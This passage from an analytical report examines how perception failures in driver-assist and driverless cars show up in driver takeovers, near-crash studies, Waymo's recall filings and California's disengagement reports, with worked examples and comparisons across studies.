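With invented values of 80%, 50%, 70% and 70%, the hit rate is about 20%. If drivers looked at the road only 60% of the time, the hit rate would fall to about 15%. The fleet would then record a quarter fewer takeovers for perception failures even though the software was no better.

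Drivers seem less attentive when a system is on. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems for *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*. All three groups said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving while using the system. An MIT study also found that drivers tend to look away from the road more often with Autopilot, according to InsideEVs' *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study*.

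Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after a warning from its driver monitoring system, and considers this evidence that drivers were highly attentive. However, a driver who received no warning might still have missed an error.

Even an attentive driver usually learns of a perception failure only from the car's behaviour. Takeover data therefore over-represent failures that make the car brake, swerve or head towards something.

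Trust affects a driver's decision to take over. A driver who trusts the software may wait to see whether it handles the situation, while a wary one takes over before it can fail. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of the interviews in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), Tesla users described switching Autopilot off because they thought it unsuited to curves, hills or merging lanes. The drivers' expectations also change as they get used to each software version.

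Early takeovers are common. Researchers at MIT annotated 18,928 occasions when Autopilot switched off and identified about 8,700 "tricky situations", according to the abstract quoted in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. *MIT Study*, a post by Rei on the technology site Slashdot, reports that drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of these situations and responded quickly in another 4.5%, with no slow or missed responses. When a driver acts in anticipation, the log may contain no error, so engineers cannot tell whether perception would have failed.

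The absence of missed responses offers limited reassurance, because the researchers looked for tricky situations around moments when Autopilot switched off and could easily have missed hazards that the driver never reacted to. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users* likewise argues that the study falls well short of showing that concerns about Autopilot are unfounded.

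Some failures also end before the driver can respond. Wang and Zhou cite earlier research in which drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. People respond faster to danger, but a ghost object that makes the car brake for half a second may still disappear before the driver can react.

### Driverless cars and remote assistance

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so it produces no data on driver takeovers. Test cars with safety drivers still do, and California required companies to report these takeovers until 2026. But operators can no longer compare the software with a human's reaction on driverless trips with passengers, which are the trips that matter most.

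In driverless cars, requests for remote assistance replace part of the signal that driver takeovers provide. When a car cannot determine how to proceed, for instance at an improvised roadblock, it can send its camera views to a remote worker, who explains the scene or suggests a path. These requests are a good source of scenes that are difficult for the software, and the worker's answer can serve as a human label for the scene.

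Requests for help do not replace an independent observer, because the software usually triggers them and does not do so when it is wrong with high confidence. In this respect, a request is more like a high uncertainty score than a driver takeover.

Requests for help are noisy labels too. A car may request help because it needs permission to cross a solid line around a parked lorry, even though it has detected everything correctly. The number of requests also depends on how much uncertainty triggers a request, so lowering that threshold increases requests even though perception is no worse.

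## Near misses in naturalistic driving studies

Near misses can happen to any car, including a driverless one, whereas driver takeovers occur only in cars where somebody supervises an automated function. Many near misses can be seen in the car's movements, such as hard braking just before an obstacle. Much of what researchers know about near misses comes from naturalistic driving studies, which use cameras and sensors to record people's everyday driving.

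Even a large naturalistic driving study records few crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) estimate in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* that near-crashes are roughly 10 to 15 times as common. They define a near-crash as an event in which a driver, pedestrian, cyclist or animal had to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash. If crashes and near-crashes arise from the same circumstances and differ only in the last-second manoeuvre, researchers can identify those circumstances much sooner by studying near-crashes.

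### Measuring how close it was

A near miss causes no measurable damage, so researchers calculate surrogate safety measures from the movements of the road users. Three are especially common.

Time to collision is the time left before two road users collide if neither changes speed or direction:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed.

Post-encroachment time applies where two paths cross. It is the time between the first road user leaving the crossing point and the second one reaching it:

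post-encroachment time = arrival of the second − departure of the first.

Required deceleration, the braking needed to avoid a collision, appeared earlier for stationary obstacles. For a vehicle ahead that keeps its speed, the formula uses the closing speed:

required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap).

Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s is 20 m behind a lorry travelling at 15 m/s. The gap closes at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 20 ÷ 10 = 2 seconds. The required deceleration is 10² ÷ (2 × 20) = 2.5 m/s², or about a quarter of g, the acceleration due to gravity. This is moderate braking, but the required deceleration rises quickly if the driver hesitates.

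| Delay before braking | Gap left | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² (0.25 g) |
| 1 second | 10 m | 1 s | 5 m/s² (0.51 g) |
| 1.5 seconds | 5 m | 0.5 s | 10 m/s² (1.02 g) |

The last value is more than ordinary tyres can deliver, so the car would hit the lorry.

Each measure misses some close encounters. Time to collision is undefined when one car follows another at the same speed, even if they are only 3 m apart. A cyclist who clears a crossing point 0.8 seconds before a car arrives may never have been on a collision course with it, in which case only the post-encroachment time shows how close they came.

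### The 100-Car study and SHRP 2

*The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) describes the first large naturalistic study with instrumented vehicles, in which 241 people drove 100 cars about 2 million miles in and around Washington, DC. Each car had five cameras, accelerometers, and radar facing forwards and backwards. The drivers had 82 crashes, including minor contacts such as striking a kerb, but the police received reports of only 15.

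The team could not watch all 43,000 hours of video, so software searched the sensor data for unusual movements and saved 90 seconds around each one. It flagged any braking of at least 0.6 g, braking of 0.5 g if the time to collision was four seconds or less, and braking of 0.4 g if the time to collision was that short and the vehicle ahead was within 100 feet. Other rules covered sideways acceleration, swerving and vehicles approaching fast from behind. Drivers could also press a button to mark an event.

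In the lorry example, a driver who braked at once would not have reached any of the braking thresholds, while one who waited one second would have reached the 0.5 g threshold. The rules therefore detect a hazard when the driver reacts late, but miss the same hazard when the driver handles it well.

Reviewers watched more than 110,000 flagged events and accepted 10,548 as relevant to safety. Of these, 69 were crashes with complete data and 761 were near-crashes, so reviewers watched about 145 events for each near-crash. Dingus and colleagues report that a trained reviewer could check about 50 events an hour, so the review would have taken about 2,200 hours.

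The team had hoped that fewer than 30% of flags would be false, but car drivers braked and steered much more variably than the truck drivers in their earlier studies. Many near-crashes looked almost identical to ordinary driving in the sensor data. The team estimated that a better rule, combining several measurements, could keep 71.9% of the near-crashes but would also accept 20.2% of the false candidates. They concluded that software could not yet identify near-crashes without a person checking the video.

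The successor study, part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), ran at six US sites from 2010 to 2013. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports 3,358 vehicles, 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* gives the distance driven as about 35 million miles. The main braking threshold for selecting candidate events was 0.65 g, with a lower threshold of 0.3 g for freeways. Reviewers again checked the candidates on video.

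| | 100-Car | SHRP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | about 41 | about 44 |
| Near-crashes per million miles | about 380 | about 77 |

The 100-Car study recorded near-crashes five times as often, although the crash rates were similar. Some of the difference may come from its drivers, who were younger than average and often drove in heavy traffic. The studies also used different thresholds and somewhat different definitions, so a near-crash rate is hard to interpret without knowing the criteria used to identify near-crashes.

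### Do near-crashes predict crashes?

Guo and colleagues tested the link on the 100-Car data. They used a Poisson regression, which models the expected number of crashes for each driver:

expected crashes = exp(−2.31 + 0.21 × number of near-crashes).

Each additional near-crash multiplies the expected number of crashes by exp(0.21), or 1.23. A driver with five more near-crashes than another would have almost three times as many expected crashes.

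Guo and colleagues also estimated how much various factors raise the risk of a crash, first from crashes alone and then from crashes and near-crashes together. The estimates from the combined data were more precise but always lower. They conclude that near-crashes are useful in small studies, and that a factor that looks dangerous in the combined data is probably at least as dangerous as it looks.

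The main critic is the truck safety researcher Ronald Knipling. In *Naturalistic Driving Events*, he accepts that near-crashes can help identify risky drivers but denies that this shows crashes and near-crashes share a cause. A single trait, such as a tendency to speed, could produce both kinds of event. In the 100-Car data, the weather distributions for crashes and near-crashes had a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation was only 0.18 for the factors that set off the event, such as an object in the road.

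Dingus and colleagues analysed 13 crashes and 268 near-crashes with a vehicle ahead. In 148 of the near-crashes the vehicle ahead was slowing down, but in all 13 crashes it had stopped. An engineer who ranked these scenarios by number of near-crashes would put slowing vehicles first and could underrate stationary ones, like the Honda that a Ford running BlueCruise hit in San Antonio.

Drivers also reacted less often in crashes than in near-crashes. Guo and colleagues found no evasive manoeuvre by the driver in 23 of 68 crashes and 37 of 760 near-crashes. For conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the figures were 9 of 14 and 0 of 377. The difference follows partly from the definition of a near-crash, which requires somebody to take evasive action. Guo and colleagues regard the reaction as what separates crashes from near-crashes, not as a risk factor. Knipling replies that failing to notice a danger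 is itself one of the main causes of crashes.

Knipling's argument is the stronger one for perception software. A car that never detects an obstacle doesn't brake for it, so its worst failures resemble crashes in which the driver didn't react, and near-crash data largely leave those out.

The gap seems to widen with severity. Knipling compares events from a truck study with a national sample of truck crashes that caused injury or death. The truck driver made no avoidance manoeuvre in 1.5% of the study's events and 43.8% of the crashes in the national sample. *Applying the Crash Trifecta Approach to SHRP 2 Data* reports that unsafe driving combined with a brief lapse of attention contributed to over 25% of crashes but only 5% of near-crashes.

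More recent evidence favours using near-crashes selectively. For the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), reviewers rated the severity of 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes by hand. The study concludes that near-crashes can inform models of moderate- and high-severity events, but leaves their validity for extreme crashes to future research.

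### Extrapolating to crashes that have not happened

Researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate crash risk without crash records. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any on record. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) applied the theory to right-angle crashes at urban intersections, using post-encroachment times. Other researchers have since applied it to head-on collisions during overtaking and to lane changes on freeways.

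A post-encroachment time of zero means that both road users reached the crossing point together and collided. Researchers select all encounters below some threshold u, such as one second, and fit a curve to show how quickly they become rarer towards zero. With a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard choice, the chance that one of these encounters is a crash is

(1 + ξu ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ describes the spread of the observed values and ξ the shape of the curve. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−u ÷ σ).

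Suppose cameras record 200 encounters below one second at an intersection, and σ is 0.2 seconds. The number of crashes to expect over the same period depends heavily on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Chance that an encounter is a crash | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 3.5 |

These inputs are invented, but the sensitivity is real. With only 200 encounters, researchers could easily misjudge ξ by 0.1.

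*Road safety of passing maneuvers* notes that the method also assumes the process is smooth enough to extrapolate beyond what anyone has observed. Perception failures can break this assumption. Suppose a car detects nearly all pedestrians and brakes for them with varying margins. Those margins may form a smooth curve, but they contain no information about the rare pedestrian the software doesn't detect at all, because the car doesn't brake for that person.

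### Which perception failures leave a trace

| Perception failure | Trace in the car's motion | Does it count as a near-crash? |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects a pedestrian in its path late | Hard braking or a swerve | Yes |
| The car brakes for a ghost object (phantom braking) | Hard braking with nothing ahead | Only if another road user, such as the driver behind, has to react |
| The car misses a pedestrian, who jumps back | None | Yes, but the car's motion does not show it |
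| The car misses a pedestrian who never enters its path | None | No |

Phantom braking crosses a braking threshold, but a reviewer looking for conflicts will see an empty road and may reject the clip. Engineers looking for perception failures would have to keep these rejected clips and check what the software had detected.

A near miss is harder to find when the pedestrian avoids the collision by jumping back. The 100-Car study had a category for cases in which road users came extraordinarily close and nobody reacted, apparently because they were unaware of each other. But thresholds on braking and steering cannot detect an event in which the car neither brakes nor swerves. Upload triggers based on hard braking and California's hard-braking reports miss these events too.

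Time to collision and post-encroachment time could reveal such cases, because they depend on where the pedestrian was and not on how the car reacted. But software needs the pedestrian's position to calculate them, and it usually gets that position from the car's own perception. If perception misses the pedestrian, the software can't calculate either measure.

*RAMS* (2026) tested a safety rule that switches a small onboard computer to a larger detector when the current one detects a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. The smallest detector found only 24.2% of these road users in the test images, and the rule could not respond to those the detector missed. A near-miss search that relied on the same detections would also miss those road users.

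Errors in position and speed can also hide a near miss. In the lorry example, suppose perception estimates the closing speed as 5 m/s instead of 10 m/s. The time to collision doubles to four seconds, and the required deceleration falls to 0.6 m/s², a quarter of its true value, so the event looks like ordinary driving. A ghost object can produce a record of a near miss that never happened.

Separate sensors only reduce the problem. In one crash in the 100-Car study, a driver swerved to avoid the vehicle ahead, grazed it and hit a telephone pole. The radar lost the vehicle ahead as the driver's car turned. Fixed roadside cameras have a different viewpoint, but *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* found two automatic image detection systems too inaccurate and measured post-encroachment times by hand, frame by frame. The closest equivalent for an automated car is to calculate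 the measures from offboard labels, which include some objects that onboard perception missed.

### Detecting near misses in video

Newer methods look for near misses in the video itself, so they need neither hard braking nor a list of detected objects. Some of their definitions are questionable. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes a system that classifies dashcam clips as crashes if they score above 0.5 and as near misses if they score between 0.4 and 0.5. But a score in that range may only mean the classifier is unsure, for instance because the video is blurred.

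In *VLM-AutoDrive*, Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to sort four- to six-second clips into normal driving, near-collisions and collisions. The clips came from about 10,000 Nexar dashcam videos. Before this training, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1 model classified nearly every clip as normal.

| Model after training | Precision, near-collisions | Hit rate, near-collisions | Hit rate, collisions |
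|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason1 | 69.6% | 83.3% | 54.5% |
| NVILA | 78.2% | 92.4% | 69.6% |

Frame rate had a large effect on accuracy, since the critical moment often lasts less than half a second. In one comparison, overall accuracy was 76% at 30 frames per second and 41% at 1 frame per second.

The test set contained 66 clips of each type, but near misses are extremely rare in real driving. The published figures imply that NVILA wrongly labelled 17 clips as near-collisions. At least 15 of these showed actual collisions, a mistake that matters little if the aim is to find dangerous events. At most two, or 3% of the normal clips, showed normal driving.

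Even a 3% false-alarm rate would be far too high for unfiltered video. Drivers in the 100-Car study had one near-crash every 57 hours, or about one in 41,000 five-second clips. With near-crashes that rare, the model would produce roughly 1,300 false alarms for each one it found, and its precision would fall from 78.2% to less than 0.1%.

The model could be more useful as a second filter, applied to the 110,000 events that the 100-Car software flagged. If it performed equally well on those events, reviewers would have to watch only about 4,000 clips, including about 700 of the 761 near-crashes. It would probably do worse, because many of the flagged events involve hard braking and look more like near misses than normal driving does. Filtering by motion first would also bring back the weakness of the motion thresholds, since the model would never receive a clip of a pedestrian for whom the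 car did not brake.

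## Waymo's safety recalls: how failures surfaced in a driverless fleet

Near-miss searches depend heavily on hard braking and swerving, but a driverless car can fail without doing either. It may drive smoothly past a stopped school bus or along a lane closed for roadwork, with no driver to intervene. Waymo's recall filings give dates for several such failures and the company's response.

When a manufacturer decides its vehicles have a safety defect, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates vehicle safety. The report describes the defect, the remedy and the events that led to the decision. Waymo owns its robotaxis and updates their software itself, so in several cases every car had the updated software before the company filed.

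### School buses, autumn 2025

Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its red lights flashing or stop arm out. Waymo gives this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

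The new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the stop arm had folded back. Field monitoring detected the event, but Waymo only later recognised it as the first known case. It did not lead to a citation; the first citation came on 25 September. In October engineers investigated why cars were passing school buses with extended stop arms more often, and found the behaviour.

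By then, an Atlanta television station, WXIA-TV, had shown a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October, and its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. The car in Atlanta first stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to students getting off. NHTSA also dates this event to 22 September, so it may be the one that Waymo's monitoring found, but the two descriptions differ.

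On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The fix reached the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem, along with data on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The first cars received the fix 44 days after the first known event, and the last ones after 56 days. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks.

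### Noticing that a rate has risen

Waymo does not explain in the filing how it tested for an increase, and a real increase can be hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a fleet averages two events of some kind per week, then records six in one week. If the underlying rate has not changed and the events are independent, the Poisson distribution gives a 1.7% chance of six or more. If the company tracks only that kind of event, this is fairly strong evidence of an increase. But a company that tracks 200 kinds, each with the same average, would get about three such alarms every week by chance.

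Waiting another week gives more certainty. If that week also brings six, the total is 12 against an expected four, and the chance of a total that high is 0.09%. Across all 200 kinds, a false alarm this strong would occur about once in 11 weeks. However, the fleet would drive with any defect for the extra week.

Rate monitoring counts outcomes, so it can expose a cause that nobody anticipated. An engineer could have listed "passes a school bus with its stop arm out" as an outcome to monitor without foreseeing that a new prediction method would interact badly with a rule about yielding. But the monitoring only covers outcomes that someone has listed, and if the car overlooks the stop arm, offboard software or a witness has to catch the violation.

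The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by late November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from NHTSA's Tanya Topka. The district wrote that one Waymo car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. At least some of the city's school buses have cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm, recording the encounter from outside the Waymo car.

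### The same outcome after the fix

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the district also reported that five of its incidents took place in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of these incidents could have involved the old version.

Later evidence is harder to explain that way. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo has said it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents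 It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The preliminary account is from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

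A count of passed buses would include this case with those from the previous autumn, although the software fix did not address wrong answers from remote workers. The case also shows the risk of treating a remote worker's answer as a correct label for the scene.

### Flood water and closed freeways, 2026

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) contains Waymo's account of an empty car that reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. When Waymo filed in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing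 one.

Perception did its job here, at least in part, since the car detected the water. The weakness lay in the response.

In the Phoenix freeway cases, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had put measures in place, including better awareness of closures.

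On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told reporters that the trouble began as the car approached where lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026).

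The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. On 1 June the Safety Board asked for more information, and on 8 June it decided on a recall. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo rolled out new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

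The problem recurred in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight events between 1 October and 6 November in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. It updated the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to such lanes, but on 9 November three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a recall on 19 November, with the remedy still in development. Rivers puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

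Waymo filed a second recall that day, over officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked the officer from view and a collision occurred. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the software update on 6 November. The obstruction may have been the triggering condition, if the car lost or misapplied the officer's last instruction while the officer was hidden.

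### Earlier recalls: a towed truck, a pole, and gates

Waymo's February 2024 recall stemmed from two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. One Waymo car hit the pickup, and a second hit it a few minutes later, Quartz reported. Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which made the software mispredict the pickup's path, according to *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck*. Waymo began rolling out a fix on 20 December. All 444 cars had it by 12 January 2024, according to NHTSA (2024).

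On 21 May 2024, an empty car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed, as Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*. *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Recalled After Driving Into Pole* (Hope, 2024) reports that the software had "assigned a low damage score" to the pole. This suggests the car detected the pole but treated a collision with it as minor. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a safety blog, speculates that the car could have driven straight down the alley without trouble. If so, the triggering condition was the combination of a pole and a pullover maneuver. Waymo changed both the software and the map, and all 672 cars had the remedy by 6 June.

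Collisions with chains and gates took far longer to address. NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024 and cited seven such collisions, the earliest on 4 December 2022. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo states that it had already identified the problem internally and that software updates were in progress. It told NHTSA of nine more collisions between February and December 2024. The main software release began on 7 November 2024, and the Safety Board decided on a recall in May 2025.

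### The cases side by side

The last column counts from the first event listed to the first software change or operating limit with a known date.

| Condition | What failed | First sign | Events listed | Days to mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains and gates, from 2022 | Detection or response | Collisions | 16 | 704 |
| Pickup towed backwards, 2023 | Prediction of its path | Collision | 2 | 9 |
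| Pole beside a pullover, 2024 | Probably the decision | Collision | 1 | 8 |
| Stopped school bus, 2025 | Prediction, then decision | Field monitoring; a TV report led to the inquiry | 13, including 12 citations | 44 |
| Ramp closure signs, April 2026 | Perception | Not stated | 6 | 9 or more |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Decision | Not stated | 1 | 0 |
| Cones on a freeway, May 2026 | Perception, decision or both | Not stated | 7 | 1 |
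| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Perception, decision or both | Unclear | 11 | Up to 36, for an update that fell short |
| Officer hidden from view, 2026 | Unclear | Collision | 1 reported | Unknown |

The ramp closure signs are the only clear case of missed or unrecognised objects, which matters for the choice of search method. Comparing onboard and offboard perception would probably have revealed nothing wrong at the flooded road, because both systems would have detected water. Near-miss measures would also have registered little, since the car slowed and hit nobody. Finding such a case requires judging the driving itself, as Waymo's Critic is meant to do.

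The events also cluster in time, and the 13 freeway events in the spring recall fell on three days. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so a badly marked closure can cause the same failure in one car after another until the closure ends or the company intervenes. Thirteen events on three days therefore provide much less information than 13 spread over a year, but a fast response can prevent repeats. An alert within minutes of the first collision with the towed pickup might have kept the second car away.

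### Limiting where the cars drive

In the 2025 and 2026 filings, the Field Safety Committee handles the immediate response and the Safety Board decides whether to recall. The recall date is therefore not a reliable indication of when Waymo learned of a failure. The board made its decision four days after Waymo set operating limits in the flood case, 15 days after Waymo completed the fix in the school-bus case, and 126 days after Waymo completed the fix in the case of chains and gates.

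A company can limit where or when its cars operate before anyone knows what caused a failure. Waymo could keep its cars off freeways without waiting the weeks that engineers needed to change how the cars handle construction zones. Such limits work best when the company can identify the dangerous areas on a map or the dangerous conditions from a weather forecast.

School buses are harder to avoid by restricting where the cars drive, because they stop on ordinary streets. The Austin school district instead asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off hours. Topka asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. The school-bus recall filing lists only software changes as the remedy.

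A restriction written for one condition may also fail to cover the next one that causes trouble. The measures taken after the Phoenix events dealt with awareness of freeway closures, and a month later the Bay Area cars drove between cones.

### Gaps in the record

Waymo left the standard recall form's field for the cause of the defect blank or marked it "not reported" in all six recalls from February 2024 to June 2026. It usually gave some explanation elsewhere on the form, but seldom enough to identify the triggering condition. For example, an outside engineer cannot tell from the freeway filing whether the spacing of the cones, the lighting or a nearby vehicle triggered the failure.

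The forms also omit any measure of exposure. At two million miles a week, the 12 school-bus citations average about one per 1.2 million miles between the first and the last. The failure rate per encounter with a stopped school bus would be more useful, but calculating it would require Waymo to publish the number of encounters. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether a run of events reflects worse software, a larger fleet or the start of the school year.

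Waymo's recall filings include almost nothing about how it searches for failures. Waymo attributes its discovery of the first school-bus event only to "field monitoring". The flood and freeway filings do not state who or what first flagged the events, which could have been the Critic, a remote worker, a passenger or the police. Waymo also did not list the events that its committees reviewed and set aside. In May 2026 the Field Safety Committee acted on the seven Bay Area events "and other events", but the freeway filing does not describe those other events.

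NHTSA's list can also have gaps. The agency cited seven collisions with chains and gates through 25 April 2024, but at least one of the nine that Waymo added happened within that period, on 28 February 2024. Federal crash-reporting rules determine part of what the agency receives. If Waymo finds a weakness and corrects it in a routine release without judging it a safety defect, it won't appear in a recall filing.

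## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

California collected a broader record than recall filings, which cover only weaknesses that a company has judged to be safety defects. From 2014, companies that tested automated driving systems on the state's public roads had to send its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly list of disengagements, which the DMV published. The state dropped this requirement in 2026.

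### What companies had to report

The reporting rule applied to companies with a testing permit, whether or not their cars had a driver on board. A disengagement counted if the car detected "a failure of the autonomous technology" or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately (definition quoted in Waymo, 2016). By 2022, each entry listed the date, the vehicle, the type of road, who ended automated mode, and a description of the facts.

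The state supplied no list of causes to choose from. Test drivers wrote the descriptions using prompts from their own companies, according to Khan, LeMaster and Najm of the US transport department in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2024). The prompts varied widely in detail, and some changed from one year to the next.

The rule did not require companies to report tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation, or any tests of Level 2 systems. Jalopnik's *Self-Driving Cars Still Have A Lot To Learn* noted that Tesla was missing from the 2021 reports because it preferred to let customers try out its Level 2 software. The rule also exempted cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service, so the reports stopped covering a company's cars when they began to carry the public.

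Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in California between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week nationwide in autumn 2025, according to NHTSA, and at that rate would cover the same distance in under five weeks.

### What researchers could extract

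Boggs, Arvin and Khattak studied the reports from September 2014 to November 2018, and Khan and colleagues summarise their results. Test cars drove about 3.7 million miles in that period and disengaged 159,840 times, or once every 23 miles. About 147,000 of the entries came from two companies that described every driver takeover only as "operator takeover". Boggs and colleagues removed these entries, along with planned tests of new features, events in parking facilities or outside the system's intended operating conditions, and entries with no identifiable cause or initiator.

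That left 5,731 disengagements, less than 4% of the total. Drivers initiated 75% of them. Planning accounted for 35%, software and hardware problems for 26%, and perception for 21%.

Khan and colleagues analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023, which contain 14,778 disengagements. Drivers initiated 86% of them, sometimes only as a precaution. The reports contain 542 distinct descriptions, so companies used each one 27 times on average. Among entries with a known cause, 24% concerned prediction, 21% planning and 17% perception.

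The ranking depends heavily on Apple, which submitted 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of the 2023 reports. Based on the shares that Khan and colleagues give for each company, Apple accounts for about 97% of prediction entries. Without Apple, prediction would fall to roughly 2% of known causes and perception would rise to about 20%. Prediction's place as the leading cause of disengagement in the national study therefore mostly reflects Apple's software, or how its drivers filled in a form.

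Perception's share of entries also changed abruptly at other companies. Between the two years, it fell from 45% to 25% at Waymo and rose from 41% to 85% at the Hungarian developer aiMotive. These shifts may reflect changes in the software, the prompts, or both. Motional attributed at least 90% of its disengagements to the "system" in both years.

The study by Fu and colleagues gives the most useful breakdown for this subject of the 2021 disengagements, because it separates insufficiencies from faults. Insufficiencies caused 69% of disengagements and faults caused 14%. Another 9% had no clear cause, and in the remaining 8% the system had correctly handed over control without a hazard. Half of the insufficiencies were in the software's model of the world, which includes maps, the vehicle's position and predictions as well as detected objects.

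Fu and colleagues did not try to classify triggering conditions, because that would have required detailed knowledge of each car's hardware and software. They found the reports ambiguous, so they also watched 32 public videos of test drives, just over ten hours in all. Many videos showed the car's display, so a viewer could compare it with the road and notice, for example, a missing traffic light. They found 71 scenes with an output insufficiency, 62 of them potentially dangerous. People choose which drives to publish, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often such scenes occur, but the videos show individual errors that could not be seen from a one-line description.

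*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety Through Chaid Modeling* (Baş Kaman and Yücel, 2025) applied text mining to 17,406 reports from 2021 to 2023. It identified planning inconsistencies, detection failures and hardware malfunctions as major factors. The number of disengagements peaked in summer and autumn, but this may only be because companies drove more in those months.

| Study | Period | Disengagements analysed | Initiated by drivers | Attributed to perception |
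|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boggs and colleagues | 2014–2018 | 5,731 of 159,840 | 75% | 21% |
| Fu and colleagues | 2021 | over 2,500 | Not stated | Not separated from maps, position and prediction |
| Khan and colleagues | 2022–2023 | 14,778 | 86% | 17% of known causes |
| Baş Kaman and Yücel | 2021–2023 | 17,406 | 86% | A major factor |

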